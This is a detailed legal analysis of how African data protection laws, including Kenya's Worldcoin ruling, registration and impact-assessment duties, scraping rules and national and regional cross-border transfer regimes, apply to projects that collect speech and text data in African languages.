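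In August 2023 thousands of people queued at a Nairobi conference centre to have their eyes scanned, according to Nairobi Law Monthly's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans iris data after High Court ruling* (2026). The ODPC cancelled the companies' registration in September. It also issued an enforcement notice, according to JURIST's *Office of Data Protection Commissioner finds WorldCoin violated data protection regulations* (2023). By then Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights organisation, had gone to court with four other groups.

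Justice Aburili ruled on 5 May 2025 that the consent was not free, specific or informed. Besides the payment, she cited vague disclosures and local agents who installed the app and accepted the terms on users' behalf. The companies also treated one consent as if it covered many kinds of processing, and there was no evidence that they had explained the long-term risks.

The judge reasoned that people might feel they had to agree in order to get the payment, especially if they were vulnerable and did not know their rights. She described the tokens as a way of "luring desperate and poor Kenyans".

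The companies argued that they had submitted an impact assessment and updated it. The ODPC replied that the assessment did not meet the legal standard, and the judge found a breach of section 31. She also found that the companies had started processing data before registering, had no legal ground under section 30 and had sent data abroad unlawfully.

The court quashed the decision to collect the data. It barred the four foreign companies and their Kenyan agent from using the Orb to collect more data without an adequate impact assessment, or with consent induced by the cryptocurrency. It gave them seven days to erase the biometric data under the ODPC's supervision. The judge refused to order the government to issue guidelines on the commercial use of personal data because work on such rules was already under way.

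The ODPC confirmed the deletion on 20 January 2026, more than eight months after the ruling. The published accounts mention no appeal, and Nairobi Law Monthly describes the deletion as the end of the legal battle. Prosecutors had closed a separate criminal investigation in June 2024 without further action.

### Does the ruling forbid paying for voices?

On a broad reading of the consent rules, payment might make consent invalid, because almost every paid contributor agrees partly for the money and anyone who refuses consent does not get paid. If that alone made consent invalid, AfriVoices-KE would have a serious problem, because about 28% of its contributors were unemployed and another 26% were students.

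The narrower reading is more convincing. The judge relied on several faults together, and her order mentions only Worldcoin's own cryptocurrency. She did not set a maximum payment or rule on wages for work. An iris scan takes little effort, so the reward was mostly for the data. A voice contributor, however, spends hours describing pictures or reading aloud, and Wanzare and colleagues say they paid more than Kenya's minimum wage. Refusing to pay for that work would be unfair in a different way.

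Still, the judgment gives voice projects reasons to be careful. They should base pay on time and effort, and pay the same to people who refuse publication or withdraw later. They should also review how they pay recruiters. AfriVoices-KE paid its coordinators for Maasai and Somali KSh 700 for each participant who completed an hour of validated speech. There is no sign that the coordinators misled anyone, but a fee like this rewards recruiters for signing people up quickly. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on the number of participants should explain the project and take consent.

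The ruling also makes it easier to bring a case, because the court allowed organisations to sue even though none of their own data was involved. A voice project could therefore face a claim even if no contributor complained. The orders also bound Platinum De Plus, the Kenyan agent, so the ruling is relevant to any local partner that recruits speakers for a foreign company.

### What must a team do before recording?

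Section 18 of Kenya's Act requires controllers and processors to register before they process personal data. The 2021 registration regulations exempt some small organisations, but not educational institutions. The regulations set a fee of KSh 4,000 for public bodies, charities and the smallest businesses, rising to KSh 40,000 for large companies. The certificate should arrive within 14 days and lasts two years.

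Nigeria requires registration only from controllers and processors "of major importance". The Nigeria Data Protection Commission's guidance of February 2024 sets the lowest threshold at processing data on more than 200 people in six months, so a project that records 250 Hausa speakers in that time would have to register. The guidance sets fees of 10,000 to 250,000 naira. South Africa has no register of controllers, but an organisation must register its information officer, the person responsible for compliance.

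Lawmakers may add to these duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Africa's Data Protection Reforms* describes a Nigerian bill, HB.2436, that would make app developers register and carry out an impact assessment every year. The bill could cover a team that builds its own recording app. In Kenya, the parliamentary inquiry into Worldcoin led to a proposal that foreign companies prove they have registered with local regulators before registering as controllers.

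An impact assessment describes the planned processing, its risks to people and what the team will do about those risks. Kenya and Nigeria require one when the risk is likely to be high. Kenya's regulation 49 lists sensitive data and large-scale processing among the triggers, so most speech projects there should do one. The team must submit the report 60 days before processing starts, the longest fixed wait in the Kenyan process. South Africa's regulations make the information officer responsible for an assessment whatever the level of risk.

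For a voice project, the assessment should cover server security, but also whether the prompts invite people to talk about illness or debt, whether any dialect group is so small that its speakers could be identified, and what someone could do with a cloned voice. The findings may change the design, so the team should write the assessment before finishing the prompts and the app.

Ethics approval is a separate requirement. An ethics committee decides whether the research treats participants fairly, and its approval does not supply a legal ground or replace registration. Kenya also requires a research licence from its National Commission for Science, Technology and Innovation. Wanzare and colleagues had both ethics approval and a licence for their project. They do not mention an impact assessment or registration, though the universities may well have completed these too. Nigeria and South Africa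 rely mainly on ethics committees, while research in Rwanda also needs a national permit. Munung and colleagues list Gabon, Guinea and Senegal among the countries where the data protection authority must also approve the research.

In South Africa, a project may also have to wait for the regulator's prior authorisation under sections 57 and 58 before sending sensitive data to a country without adequate protection. The regulator has four weeks to decide whether to investigate in detail, and an investigation can take up to 13 more weeks.

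### Text scraped from public websites

Scraping means using software to copy text from websites in bulk. Being public online does not by itself make text lawful to use under data protection law, though many teams assume it does. Copyright is a separate problem.

Kenya's section 28 covers public records as well as data that people have deliberately made public, and South Africa's section 12 is similar. Both sections relax only the rule about where data may come from, so the team still needs a lawful ground under section 30 in Kenya or section 11 in South Africa. Nigeria's section 25 has no exception for public data.

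Section 45 of Kenya's act and section 27 of South Africa's permit the processing of sensitive data that the person concerned has made public. A woman who writes about her own diabetes on an open Hausa forum has probably done this, but if she writes about her neighbour's diabetes, the neighbour has not made it public. Similarly, a news report naming someone accused of a crime does not count as that person's own disclosure.

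A team that scrapes websites can't realistically get consent from thousands of authors, so legitimate interests is usually the most plausible legal ground for collecting ordinary personal data. The argument for using it is strongest for text that people wrote for a wide audience, such as encyclopaedia articles, and weaker for posts in a small community forum. Removing usernames, phone numbers and private individuals' names strengthens the argument, as does leaving out health and religious forums. The team should also publish a notice that lists the websites and tells people how to object.

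Reusing someone else's scraped corpus does not avoid these duties. Wang and colleagues combine contributions from All Voices volunteers with large web collections such as ParaCrawl and CCAligned. The volunteers consented, but the people who wrote or appear in the web pages did not give the Lab their consent. The paper's cleaning steps deal with formatting, language and translation quality, and none is meant to remove personal details.

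Article 82 of Angola's draft data protection law would make it a crime to scrape, copy or transfer personal data without legal authorisation or the person's consent, whatever the purpose, according to Future of Privacy Forum. Offenders could face prison or a fine, and the penalties would double if they bypassed security measures, made money from the data or took sensitive data.

Since the offence applies regardless of purpose, a research project would have no automatic defence. Liability would depend largely on whether "legal authorisation" includes an ordinary ground such as legitimate interests. If it does not, the offence could seriously hinder work on languages such as Umbundu, for which the African Languages Lab has only about 5 million tokens of text and no audio.

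Angola's data protection agency opened a consultation in March 2025 on the draft, which would revise a law from 2011. The draft was still a proposal when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed it, some time after November 2025. A team planning to scrape Angolan websites should check with the agency whether the offence has since become law.

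## What must happen before the data leaves a country?

Even if a contributor in Kisumu has validly agreed to a recording, the team needs a further legal basis before storing the file in Ireland or sharing it with a partner in Lagos. Most African data protection acts set separate conditions for cross-border transfers. In *Cross-border data sharing for research in Africa*, Staunton, Edgcumbe and colleagues (2025) compared ten countries that had data protection acts in September 2024 and found extra conditions for transfers in all except Ghana.

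The *Guidance Note on Cross Border Data Transfer* (2026) from Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner counts it as a transfer when people in Kenya share their own data with an organisation abroad. A phone app that sends each clip straight to a foreign server would therefore make a transfer with the first recording, so the team needs its transfer basis ready before launch. *Kenya's ODPC Issues 2026 Cross-Border Transfer Guidance*, a summary by the privacy compliance vendor Captain Compliance, adds that foreign cloud storage and access from another country also count. Data that only passes through Kenya on its way elsewhere does not count.

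The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner expects teams to tell people about a transfer when they collect the data and again when the transfer happens. If the app uploads directly, one explanation can cover both. A team that decides a year later to move its recordings abroad would have to contact the speakers again, which is difficult if it has deleted their phone numbers. Teams should also send only the data the recipient needs. For example, a transcription firm needs the audio but not the payment records.

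### Adequacy decisions

An adequacy decision is the simplest route for a team that wants to send data abroad. A data protection authority examines another country's law and, if it finds the protection good enough, organisations can usually send data there without adding safeguards. But few African authorities have made such decisions. King'ori (2025), in *Cross-Border Data Flows in Africa*, reports that Botswana and Nigeria have carried out assessments, and that each country sets its own criteria even though the laws are often very similar.

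Kenya's Data Protection Act doesn't explain how to measure whether another country's data protection is adequate. CIPIT (2023), a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, pointed out this gap and proposed 13 principles to fill it. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner now says it will look at how effective a country's whole data protection framework is. A country that has ratified the African Union's data protection treaty may have a better chance of approval, but ratification does not guarantee it.

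An adequacy decision covers transfers in only one direction. According to King'ori, Bahrain recognises Nigeria's protection as adequate. This helps a company in Bahrain send data to Nigeria, but it does not help a Nigerian team send recordings to Bahrain. Even when the destination has adequate protection, the authority in Mauritius may ask a sender to show that its safeguards work.

### Contracts and group rules

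Standard contractual clauses are contract terms that an authority has already approved. The sender and recipient fill in what data they are transferring and why, and the recipient promises to protect it, even if the law in its own country is weak. Because the wording is fixed, a small university doesn't have to negotiate every term with a large cloud company. But the clauses cannot bind a foreign government, so the sender still needs to consider whether officials in the recipient's country could demand the data.

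Rwanda published model contract clauses in February 2024. In June 2025, King'ori knew of no other African country that had done so, and organisations elsewhere were writing their own contracts. Captain Compliance reports that Kenya's 2026 guidance now includes standard clauses. *Data Commissioner tightens rules on cross-border data transfers amid rising cyber threats* (Owuor, 2026) dates the guidance to April.

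The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner explains that a Kenyan team can also write its own agreement, if that agreement gives protection "essentially equivalent" to that of Kenyan law. The team can instead assess the circumstances of the transfer and conclude that the safeguards are adequate, but a written agreement is easier to defend if a contributor complains. The agreement should also cover onward transfers, where the recipient passes the data to someone else. Regulation 47 of Kenya's *Data Protection General Regulations 2021* deals with these separately.

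Wanjiku and Khaoma (2024), in *A case for continental cooperation*, consider standard clauses most effective for smaller companies and for sharing between two parties. They warn that if every country requires its own contract, the paperwork becomes a burden. Four partners who all exchange data form six pairs, and each pair must follow two sets of national rules. One agreement that all four sign, with an annex for each country, would be easier to manage.

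Binding corporate rules are internal rules that let a group of companies share data between its offices in different countries. Kenya requires the rules to name the members of the group, the kinds of data and the destination countries. They must bind every member and its employees, and provide a department that handles people's complaints promptly. The group then needs approval from the Data Commissioner and from the relevant authorities in the destination countries, and these authorities may disagree.

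A multinational company could use such rules to send Kenyan recordings to its American headquarters, but a university consortium probably couldn't. The Kenyan definition extends to "a group of entities engaged in a joint economic activity", but it's doubtful that a grant-funded research project is an economic activity. Even if it is, getting approval would take more work than signing a contract.

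### Certification and prior authorisation

Under a certification scheme, an independent body checks that the recipient meets a set privacy standard. King'ori found no African country with a working scheme for transfers in 2025, partly because nobody had set up the bodies to run one, so a language project can't rely on this route for now. Section 47(5) of Seychelles' 2023 Act lets the regulator authorise transfers to countries in a cross-border privacy rules system, and Nigeria has announced plans to join the international forum that runs one.

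Prior authorisation means the authority must approve a transfer before it happens. Some countries require it for nearly all transfers, and others only for sensitive data. A notification system is lighter because the team reports the transfer without having to wait for an answer. A team that needs authorisation should apply before it hires transcribers abroad, since the transcribers can't lawfully open the recordings until the authority approves the transfer.

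### Why is consent a weak basis for routine transfers?

Many acts allow a transfer if the person agrees to it. This can work well for a single transfer. For example, a linguist in Nairobi could ask one storyteller for permission to send her recording to a named colleague in Leiden for one study. The acts usually list consent as an exception to the transfer rules, alongside necessity for a contract, a legal claim or someone's vital interests. King'ori warns that these exceptions are meant for specific, exceptional cases, and that African authorities have given little guidance on their limits.

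A speech project moves thousands of files over months or years. If a contributor withdrew consent during that time, the team would have to delete their recordings from the foreign server too, unless it had another basis for keeping them there. Consent also covers only what the team explained, so if the example project moved its recordings from a server in Ireland to one in India, it might have to ask all 1,000 contributors again. A speaker also can't consent for other people mentioned in her recording, such as a neighbour.

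Consent's more serious weakness is that it puts no duty on the recipient. Under a contract, a foreign partner has to secure the recordings and limit further sharing. If the team has only a consent form, a partner that resells the audio hasn't broken any promise to the team, and the contributor may have no practical way to stop the resale.

Staunton and colleagues also conclude that consent is unsuitable for transferring large quantities of research data. Researchers often use broad consent, in which people agree to future studies nobody has planned yet, but some national laws may not accept it, and people can change their minds. Dynamic consent would let contributors update their choices online, but Staunton and colleagues found few examples of it in Africa. It would also suit a farmer with a shared phone less well than a student with a laptop.

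A team will often need to ask for consent. Under section 49 of Kenya's Data Protection Act, sensitive data may leave the country only with the person's consent and confirmation of appropriate safeguards, so the team also needs a contract or another safeguard.

### Evidence from health research

Health researchers face many of the same transfer rules. Staunton and colleagues based their comparison on guides to 12 countries, chosen because they had hosted projects of H3Africa, a genomics network, and had legislation available in English. Research assistants filled in a template based on European Union data protection law, and country experts reviewed the drafts. Two of the 12, Cameroon and The Gambia, had no data protection act at the time of the study, although Cameroon has since passed one.

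The guides show that consent and adequacy are the most common grounds for transfers, but countries apply adequacy so differently that researchers have to check each country's law. This should also be true for language projects, because the general transfer rules cover recordings as well as medical files. The sample leaves out Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire, where prior authorisation may matter more.

Some of the rules for health data don't carry over to language data. Health data is clearly sensitive, but it is less certain whether a voice recording is. Health researchers also have exceptions that a Dholuo speech project couldn't use. Kenya's regulations waive the requirements for consent and authorisation in certain public health situations, and Ghana's Act makes some allowance for medical research by health professionals who owe patients confidentiality.

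In other ways, language data is harder to protect than health data. Health researchers can often send coded test results to a named institution, whereas language teams send recordings of voices that people may recognise. Many teams also plan to publish the recordings, which raises further problems.

Ethics committees can also slow a transfer. *Cross-border data sharing through the lens of research ethics committee members* (Cengiz, Kabanda and Moodley, 2024) draws on interviews with 20 committee members across sub-Saharan Africa. It lists unclear or fragmented regulation and uneven expertise in data science among the obstacles to sharing.

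### Five national rules compared

The table draws mainly on King'ori's comparison of five laws, all of them in force.

| Law | Approval needed | Localisation rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, ss. 48–50 and 63 | Proof of safeguards to the Data Commissioner, or a listed necessity; consent and safeguards for sensitive data | The minister may require certain processing to use servers in Kenya | Up to KSh 5 million or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower |
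| Nigeria, ss. 41–43 and 48 | No general approval; the regulator may require notification | The regulator may name categories of data that must not leave | For controllers of major importance, up to ₦10 million or 2% of annual gross revenue, whichever is higher |
| South Africa, ss. 57, 59, 72 and 107 | Prior authorisation for sensitive or children's data going to a country without adequate protection | None | For skipping authorisation, a fine, up to 12 months in prison, or both |
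| Rwanda, arts. 48–50 and 56 | Authorisation with proof of safeguards, or another ground in art. 48; a written contract | Storage in Rwanda unless the registration certificate authorises storage abroad | One to three years in prison and a fine |
| Côte d'Ivoire, arts. 7, 11 and 51 | Prior authorisation, with some exemptions; a month's silence means refusal | No separate rule | Up to 10 million CFA francs; for companies or repeat violations, up to 500 million or 5% of annual turnover |

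Section 48 of Kenya's Data Protection Act gives a team two main options. The team can give the Data Commissioner proof of appropriate safeguards, or show that the transfer is necessary for a listed reason, such as a contract with the contributor or a matter of public interest. Necessity is hard to show if a suitable server is available in Nairobi. Section 48 doesn't mention consent, but Labhuram and Butera point out in *Crafting a comprehensive Kenyan IPDT framework* that section 25(h) allows a transfer with either proof of safeguards or consent.

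In Kenya, the stricter rule in section 49 will usually apply to speech projects, because most speaker profiles there contain sensitive data. The Act is unclear whether the Commissioner has to approve the proof before the transfer. The Commissioner can ask for a demonstration of the safeguards and suspend or prohibit the transfer. A team that has to submit an impact assessment 60 days before processing could send its transfer agreement at the same time and ask whether the Commissioner objects.

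Kenya's localisation power in section 50 covers processing that affects the state's strategic interests or revenue. Regulation 26 applies it to activities such as civil registration, elections and basic education. Recordings of adults describing pictures fall outside these categories, but a team that collects speech through a school's own systems should check whether the regulation applies.

The Kenyan fine is low for small organisations because the lower of the two limits applies. A company with an annual turnover of KSh 20 million could be fined at most KSh 200,000, or about $1,550. But contributors can also claim compensation under section 65, including for distress. An order to stop a transfer could also leave foreign transcribers without access to the data mid-project.

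Nigeria relies more on the sender's own assessment. Section 41 allows a transfer if a law, contract, set of binding corporate rules, code of conduct or certification scheme protects the data adequately at its destination. Section 42 lists what to consider when judging adequacy, including whether people there have enforceable rights. Section 43 provides exceptions, including consent from someone who knows the risks. The Act requires the team to record the basis for the transfer, but not to apply for approval each time.

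Nigeria's regulator gives more detailed instructions in its General Application and Implementation Directive, which took effect in September 2025. A team should check its contract against both the Act and the directive, and ask whether the regulator has named any categories of data that must stay in Nigeria.

South Africa's data protection act has no localisation rule. Section 72 permits a transfer if the recipient is subject to a law, binding corporate rules or an agreement that gives adequate protection, or if an exception such as consent applies. By late 2023, the regulator had not published a list of adequate countries, so senders had to assess adequacy themselves. A project sending ordinary personal data to Nairobi could compare South African and Kenyan law and also sign a contract, in case the regulator disagreed with its assessment.

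Sensitive data may also need prior authorisation under section 57. Language labels that reveal ethnic origin could bring a whole speech dataset under this rule. King'ori reads the requirement as depending on whether the foreign country provides adequate protection. A team with a strong contract might argue that it doesn't need authorisation, because section 72 accepts binding agreements. The wording allows that argument, but applying is safer. An approved code of conduct for the sector would remove the need to apply. By late 2023, South Africa's science academy had submitted one for research, but the regulator had not yet approved it.

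Rwanda has the strictest storage rule. Even if a contributor consents to a transfer, article 50 requires the team to keep personal data in Rwanda unless its registration certificate authorises storage elsewhere. The registration application must also list the countries the data may go to, so the partners need to choose a server location before they apply. Rwanda's model clauses can help with the written contract that article 49 requires, but they do not replace the storage authorisation. Rwanda's prison terms also make mistakes riskier for individual staff than in countries that only fine organisations.

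Côte d'Ivoire is strictest about timing. Under article 11 of the Ivorian law, an application counts as refused if the authority doesn't answer within a month, whereas some permit systems let the applicant go ahead when the authority misses its deadline. A team that wants to send Baoulé recordings abroad should first check whether one of the exemptions in articles 6 and 8 applies. If not, it should apply well before recording starts and follow up before the month ends.

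Côte d'Ivoire fines organisations that still fail to comply after the authority has notified them. The lower maximum is worth about €15,000 and the higher fixed amount about €760,000. The authority can also withdraw an authorisation, temporarily or permanently.

### How have courts and regulators applied the rules?

Nigeria's experience shows the risk of relying on an adequacy list. Under a 2019 regulation, the authorities drew up a "whitelist" of countries that organisations could freely send data to. The Federal High Court later found that the assessment behind the list did not meet the legal requirements for judging adequacy. King'ori writes that the court annulled the list, but according to the heading of the announcement King'ori cites, the court nullified only part of it and called for a review.

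On either account, the fault was in how the authorities had assessed the countries, so the court did not have to find any particular country unsafe. A Nigerian team with a partner in a listed country could therefore still justify a transfer with a contract and its own assessment. A team that had relied only on the list would have needed a new basis for transfers already under way.

In July 2025 the Nigerian regulator fined the pay-television company MultiChoice ₦766 million (about $500,000) for unlawful transfers and intrusive processing, according to TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor*. That was roughly 13 times the maximum fine under Kenya's Act. Because the fine covered both violations, it's impossible to tell how large it would have been for the transfers alone.

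MultiChoice's violations affected people who had never subscribed to its service. A transfer agreement for recordings should protect registered contributors and also the people speakers mention.

Kenya's High Court found, among other things, that Worldcoin had transferred data unlawfully, and it ordered the companies to erase the biometric data. A similar order could be worse than a fine for a dataset team, because the team could lose recordings that took years to collect.

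### Does Ghana's 2012 Act regulate transfers at all?

Ghana's Act has no chapter on transfers, and lawyers disagree about what this means. In *Data sharing governance in sub-Saharan Africa during public health emergencies*, Brand, Singh and colleagues (2022) rated Kenya's and South Africa's transfer rules as stringent, but argued that Ghana's Act had no provisions on transfers and could be described as giving inadequate protection. The Future of Privacy Forum also says the Act lacks a comprehensive transfer regime. Lex Mundi's *Global Data Privacy Guide*, which practising lawyers compile, lists no transfer restrictions for Ghana.

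Other lawyers treat sending a file abroad as a form of processing, because Ghana's *Data Protection Act, 2012* defines processing to include disclosing data by transmission. On this reading, all the ordinary duties apply to the transfer. The Act also deals directly with other countries in several sections. Section 30(4) requires the controller to ensure that a processor outside Ghana complies with Ghanaian law. Section 45 extends the Act to information that comes even partly from Ghana, and section 47 requires controllers to name the destination countries when they register.

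The Act covers incoming data too. Under section 18(2), a Ghanaian firm that transcribes recordings of Nigerian speakers for a Nigerian university has to follow Nigerian data protection law.

The second reading is more convincing. The critics are right that the Act has no adequacy test or special approval for transfers, but a Ghanaian team still needs a lawful ground to send recordings abroad. Templars' *Data Protection Compliance in Ghana* (2023), a law firm's guide, advises controllers to obtain consent before sending personal data to a foreign server. Lex Mundi lists no specific restrictions on transfers, but it also says that the Act's consent requirement covers them. Section 20 accepts some other grounds for ordinary data, such as a contract or a legitimate interest.

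Language labels could cause more trouble than the lack of a transfer chapter. Section 37(8) forbids processing data about race or ethnic origin unless the processing is necessary to identify and eliminate discriminatory practices and has appropriate safeguards. Read literally, this would not let a team export labels that reveal ethnic origin on the basis of consent alone. The team could argue that it needs the labels to test whether a speech recogniser works worse for some groups, and that argument would be much stronger if it ran the tests.

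### What would Ghana's Bill change?

Ghana's *Data Protection Bill, 2025* had not become law by the end of November 2026. The government introduced it in October 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum expected that Parliament could adopt it as early as 2026. But in March 2026 the communications minister said the government was still developing it (Marfo, 2026, *Govt to introduce new Data Protection Bill to regulate AI*). According to Ghana's Telecoms Chamber, a parliamentary committee urged the government to bring the bill to Parliament without delay.

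In late October, Arnold Kavaarpuo, the head of Ghana's Data Protection Commission, said that the 2012 Act was still under review, according to Graphic Online's *Ghana must protect its data sovereignty*. A month later, six members of Parliament announced a separate bill to amend the Act. Teams in Ghana should follow the 2012 Act for now, but projects lasting several years should plan for stricter rules.

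Under clause 96 of Ghana's 2025 Bill, controllers would be expected to make reasonable efforts to keep data in the country, provided that this does not impair their operations. Children's data, biometric data, health records and genetic data would have to stay in Ghana unless the authority approved a transfer and the person consented. If the authority treated voice recordings as biometric data, nearly every speech project would need its approval to send recordings abroad.

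For other transfers, the contributor would have to give written consent after learning about the risks, but consent alone would not be enough. The transfer would also have to be necessary for a listed reason, and the controller would have to assess the safeguards and get the authority's approval for large-scale transfers.

These conditions would not suit many language projects. The written consent requirement is a barrier for speakers who can't read, and Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa accept spoken consent instead. The listed reasons include contracts for educational or professional purposes, but not research in general. A university collecting Twi speech could probably describe its project as educational, but a company building a voice assistant would have a weaker case.

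The research exemption in Clause 103 is much like Kenya's, so it would not help a team that planned to let companies use its recordings. Under Clause 97, sensitive data could leave Ghana only with the consent of everyone affected and the authority's approval. If a speaker talked about her brother's illness, the team might need his consent or have to cut that part of the recording.

The Bill also covers who controls the data after it leaves. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would make personal data the property of the person concerned and treat controllers as custodians. Clauses 116 and 117 would prohibit buying and selling personal data. A foreign company that paid a Ghanaian partner for a finished set of recordings would therefore need to show that it had paid for the partner's work, not for the speakers' data.

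The separate members' bill would restrict transfers of identifiable medical datasets that lack parliamentary approval or strict local safeguards, according to Graphic Online's *6 members of Parliament initiate private bill*. The members proposed it after Ghana rejected a $109 million health aid package from the United States over data sovereignty. Recordings of patients talking to nurses could fall under the bill, but conversations about farming probably wouldn't.

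### Local copies and classes of data

A country can keep some control of data without banning its export. Graphic Online reported that Kavaarpuo has proposed keeping at least one copy of Ghana's health, financial, energy and natural resource data in the country. This rule would let a team use a foreign cloud if it also paid for local storage. It would protect Ghana's access to the data but would not stop a foreign recipient from misusing its own copy. Kavaarpuo's list does not include language data, and Ghana has only eight data centres.

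Algeria changed its 2018 data protection law in July 2025 through Law 25-11. TechCabal describes the new law as a system that classifies data and has two regimes for transfers. It is meant to keep data under national control while still allowing the transfers that trade needs. A team recording Kabyle speech in Algeria would have to find out how the law classifies the audio, transcripts and speaker profiles before choosing a foreign server.

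## Do African agreements or European law change the national rules?

No treaty so far replaces any of the national rules, so a team working in four countries still has to follow the rules of all four. The African agreements mostly bind governments, which then have to change their own laws, and the one that would do most to free the movement of data is not in force. European law, by contrast, can apply directly to organisations that handle recordings made in Africa.

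An African agreement's legal force depends on what kind of document it is. A treaty binds states that have ratified (formally accepted) it. A state that has only signed must avoid undermining the treaty but does not have to carry it out. Some regional bodies can adopt acts that bind their members. A model law has no force until a national parliament enacts it, and a policy framework is only advice. The table applies these rules to the four countries in the example project.

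| Country | Malabo Convention (July 2024 list) | Regional body's data protection text |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Not signed; consulted on joining in 2025 | East African Community: recommendations, not binding |
| Nigeria | Signed in January 2024, not ratified | ECOWAS: Supplementary Act, binding on member states |
| Rwanda | Ratified in 2019 | East African Community: recommendations, not binding |
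| South Africa | Signed in February 2023, not ratified | Southern African Development Community: model law, not binding |

### The Malabo Convention

African Union leaders adopted the Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, known as the Malabo Convention, in June 2014. It needed 15 ratifications to enter into force, which it did in June 2023. An African Union status list (2024) shows 16 parties: Angola, Cape Verde, Congo, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Guinea, Mauritania, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia, Niger, Rwanda, São Tomé and Príncipe, Senegal, Togo and Zambia.

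Article 14(6) of the Convention bars a controller from transferring personal data to a country outside the African Union unless that country ensures adequate protection. The bar does not apply if the controller first asks its national data protection authority to authorise the transfer. Because the rule depends on African Union membership, it does not restrict a transfer from Rwanda to Kenya, even though Kenya has not joined the Convention.

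The Convention has no rule on transfers between members, so it gives no one a right to move data within Africa. Rwanda's storage rule and Côte d'Ivoire's prior authorisation requirement still apply when the recipient is in another African country.

A country's constitution determines whether the Convention binds a team directly. In Senegal, a ratified treaty ranks above ordinary statutes, so a court could in principle apply it. In Ghana, a treaty changes domestic law only after Parliament passes implementing legislation. Ghana ratified the Convention in 2019, but its 2012 Act still has no adequacy test for transfers. The government may be failing in its treaty duty, but a Ghanaian university that sends Twi recordings to Canada is not breaking any adequacy rule in the Act.

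Article 10 could matter more to speech projects than the transfer rule. It calls for authorisation before anyone processes biometric data, which would include ordinary voice recordings in a country that interprets "biometric" broadly.

The African Union has planned for several years to revise the Convention. In 2022 it advertised for a consultant to review the text and suggest amendments (*Consultancy Services to Review the Malabo Convention*). Its treaty register, *OAU/AU Treaties, Conventions, Protocols & Charters*, listed no amending protocol in June 2026, so the 2014 text still applies.

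Kenya may join before any revision. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya* (2025), its data protection office held a consultation on accession in September and October 2025, after the Cabinet approved the idea. Under article 2(6) of Kenya's constitution, a ratified treaty becomes part of Kenyan law. Joining would change little for most speech projects, because section 49 of the Data Protection Act already requires both consent and safeguards before sensitive data leaves the country.

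### Regional acts, model laws and policy

West Africa has the strongest regional law. In February 2010, the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS, 2010) adopted a Supplementary Act on personal data protection, which binds member states. Article 36 allows a controller to send personal data outside the bloc only if the destination protects it adequately. The controller must first inform the data protection authority.

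The ECOWAS act makes a transfer from Lagos to Nairobi harder than it would be under the Malabo Convention, because Kenya is in the African Union but not in ECOWAS. In practice, a Nigerian team follows Nigeria's 2023 Data Protection Act, because Nigeria's constitution requires legislation before a treaty has domestic force. The ECOWAS act matters mainly as a standard Nigeria has to meet.

ECOWAS heads of state adopted a revised version of the act on 19 July 2026, according to Lukanda (2026) in *ECOWAS Strengthens Its Data Protection Framework*, an opinion article for the law firm Ofori Law Africa. National experts had approved a draft in November 2024 (ECOWAS, *Member States Experts Validate the Revised Supplementary Act A/SA.1/01/10*, 2024), and the regional parliament had supported it in May 2026 (allAfrica, *West Africa*, 2026).

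The revised act recognises standard contractual clauses for transfers within ECOWAS and sets stricter safeguards for transfers outside Africa, according to Lukanda. A team in Accra could therefore find it easier to share recordings with Lagos and harder to store them in Virginia. Lukanda does not explain how the act treats African countries outside ECOWAS, such as Kenya. Member states still have to implement the revised act, so a team should follow its national act and ask the authority when the new rules will apply.

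A country's membership of ECOWAS can change during a project. Mali left in January 2025, together with Burkina Faso and Niger. The Bambara recordings that RobotsMali helped to collect for Data Science Nigeria therefore come from a country outside the bloc. If Data Science Nigeria sends a corrected version back to Bamako, it is transferring data to a non-member.

Southern and East Africa have no equivalent binding act. The Southern African Development Community published a model data protection law in 2013. It can help a South African team understand why neighbouring countries' acts resemble each other, but no regulator can fine the team for breaching it. The East African Community has recommended since 2008 that its members pass data protection laws, but its work on common rules has produced only recommendations and drafts.

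The African Union's 2022 Data Policy Framework covers the whole continent, but it is only advice to governments. It encourages them to make their data laws compatible and to let data cross borders with safeguards. A project could quote it when asking a ministry to simplify an approval process, but the regulator would still decide the application under the national act.

### Is the African digital trade protocol in force?

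The African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA) has the most detailed African rules on moving data between countries. They are in the African Union's *Protocol to the Agreement Establishing the African Continental Free Trade Area* on Digital Trade and its annex on cross-border data transfers. Leaders adopted the protocol on 18 February 2024 and the annex a year later. The annexes form part of the protocol.

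The AfCFTA's digital trade protocol was almost certainly not in force in early December 2026. Article 47 applies the rule in the main AfCFTA Agreement, so the protocol takes effect 30 days after the 22nd ratification (Chitongo, 2026, *AfCFTA Digital Trade Protocol*). The African Union register gives neither an entry-into-force date nor a list of ratifications for the protocol, and Chitongo found the same gaps in December.

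The blank entry alone is weak evidence, because the register also lacks the 2023 date for the Malabo Convention, but two reports from 2026 support the same conclusion. In July a forum in Lagos called on governments to speed up ratification, according to AfCFTA Secretariat's *AfCFTA Digital Trade Forum Closes in Lagos with Eight Calls to Action* (2026). Two months later the free trade organisation was still seeking the first ratifications of its main protocols and hoped for support from Ghana and Kenya, according to Africa Intelligence's *AfCFTA steps up efforts to secure support for its second phase* (2026). There is no published official count, but the number of ratifications deposited by then was probably zero or close to it.

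The main AfCFTA Agreement has far more support than the digital trade protocol. By January 2026, 49 countries had deposited their ratifications of the Agreement, according to *AfCFTA shifts from treaty architecture to operational trade system amid persistent frictions* (Zhuwakinyu, 2026). Those ratifications do not count towards the 22 that the protocol needs.

Article 48 gives states five years after the protocol enters into force to align their laws with it. If the 22nd country ratified in late 2027, some national transfer rules might not change until late 2032. A project that starts now should follow the national acts, but the annex is worth reading because it shows which conditions in those acts governments may have to defend later.

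### Which projects would the data transfer annex cover?

The annex, published in the AfCFTA Secretariat's *Compiled Annexes to the African Continental Free Trade Area Protocol*, applies under article 3 only to transfers for digital trade by a "person of a State Party". The protocol defines digital trade as digitally enabled transactions in goods and services, and a person of a State Party as someone from a member country who does business in another and has substantial business operations in a member country. The annex also excludes data held by or for a state, apart from open government information.

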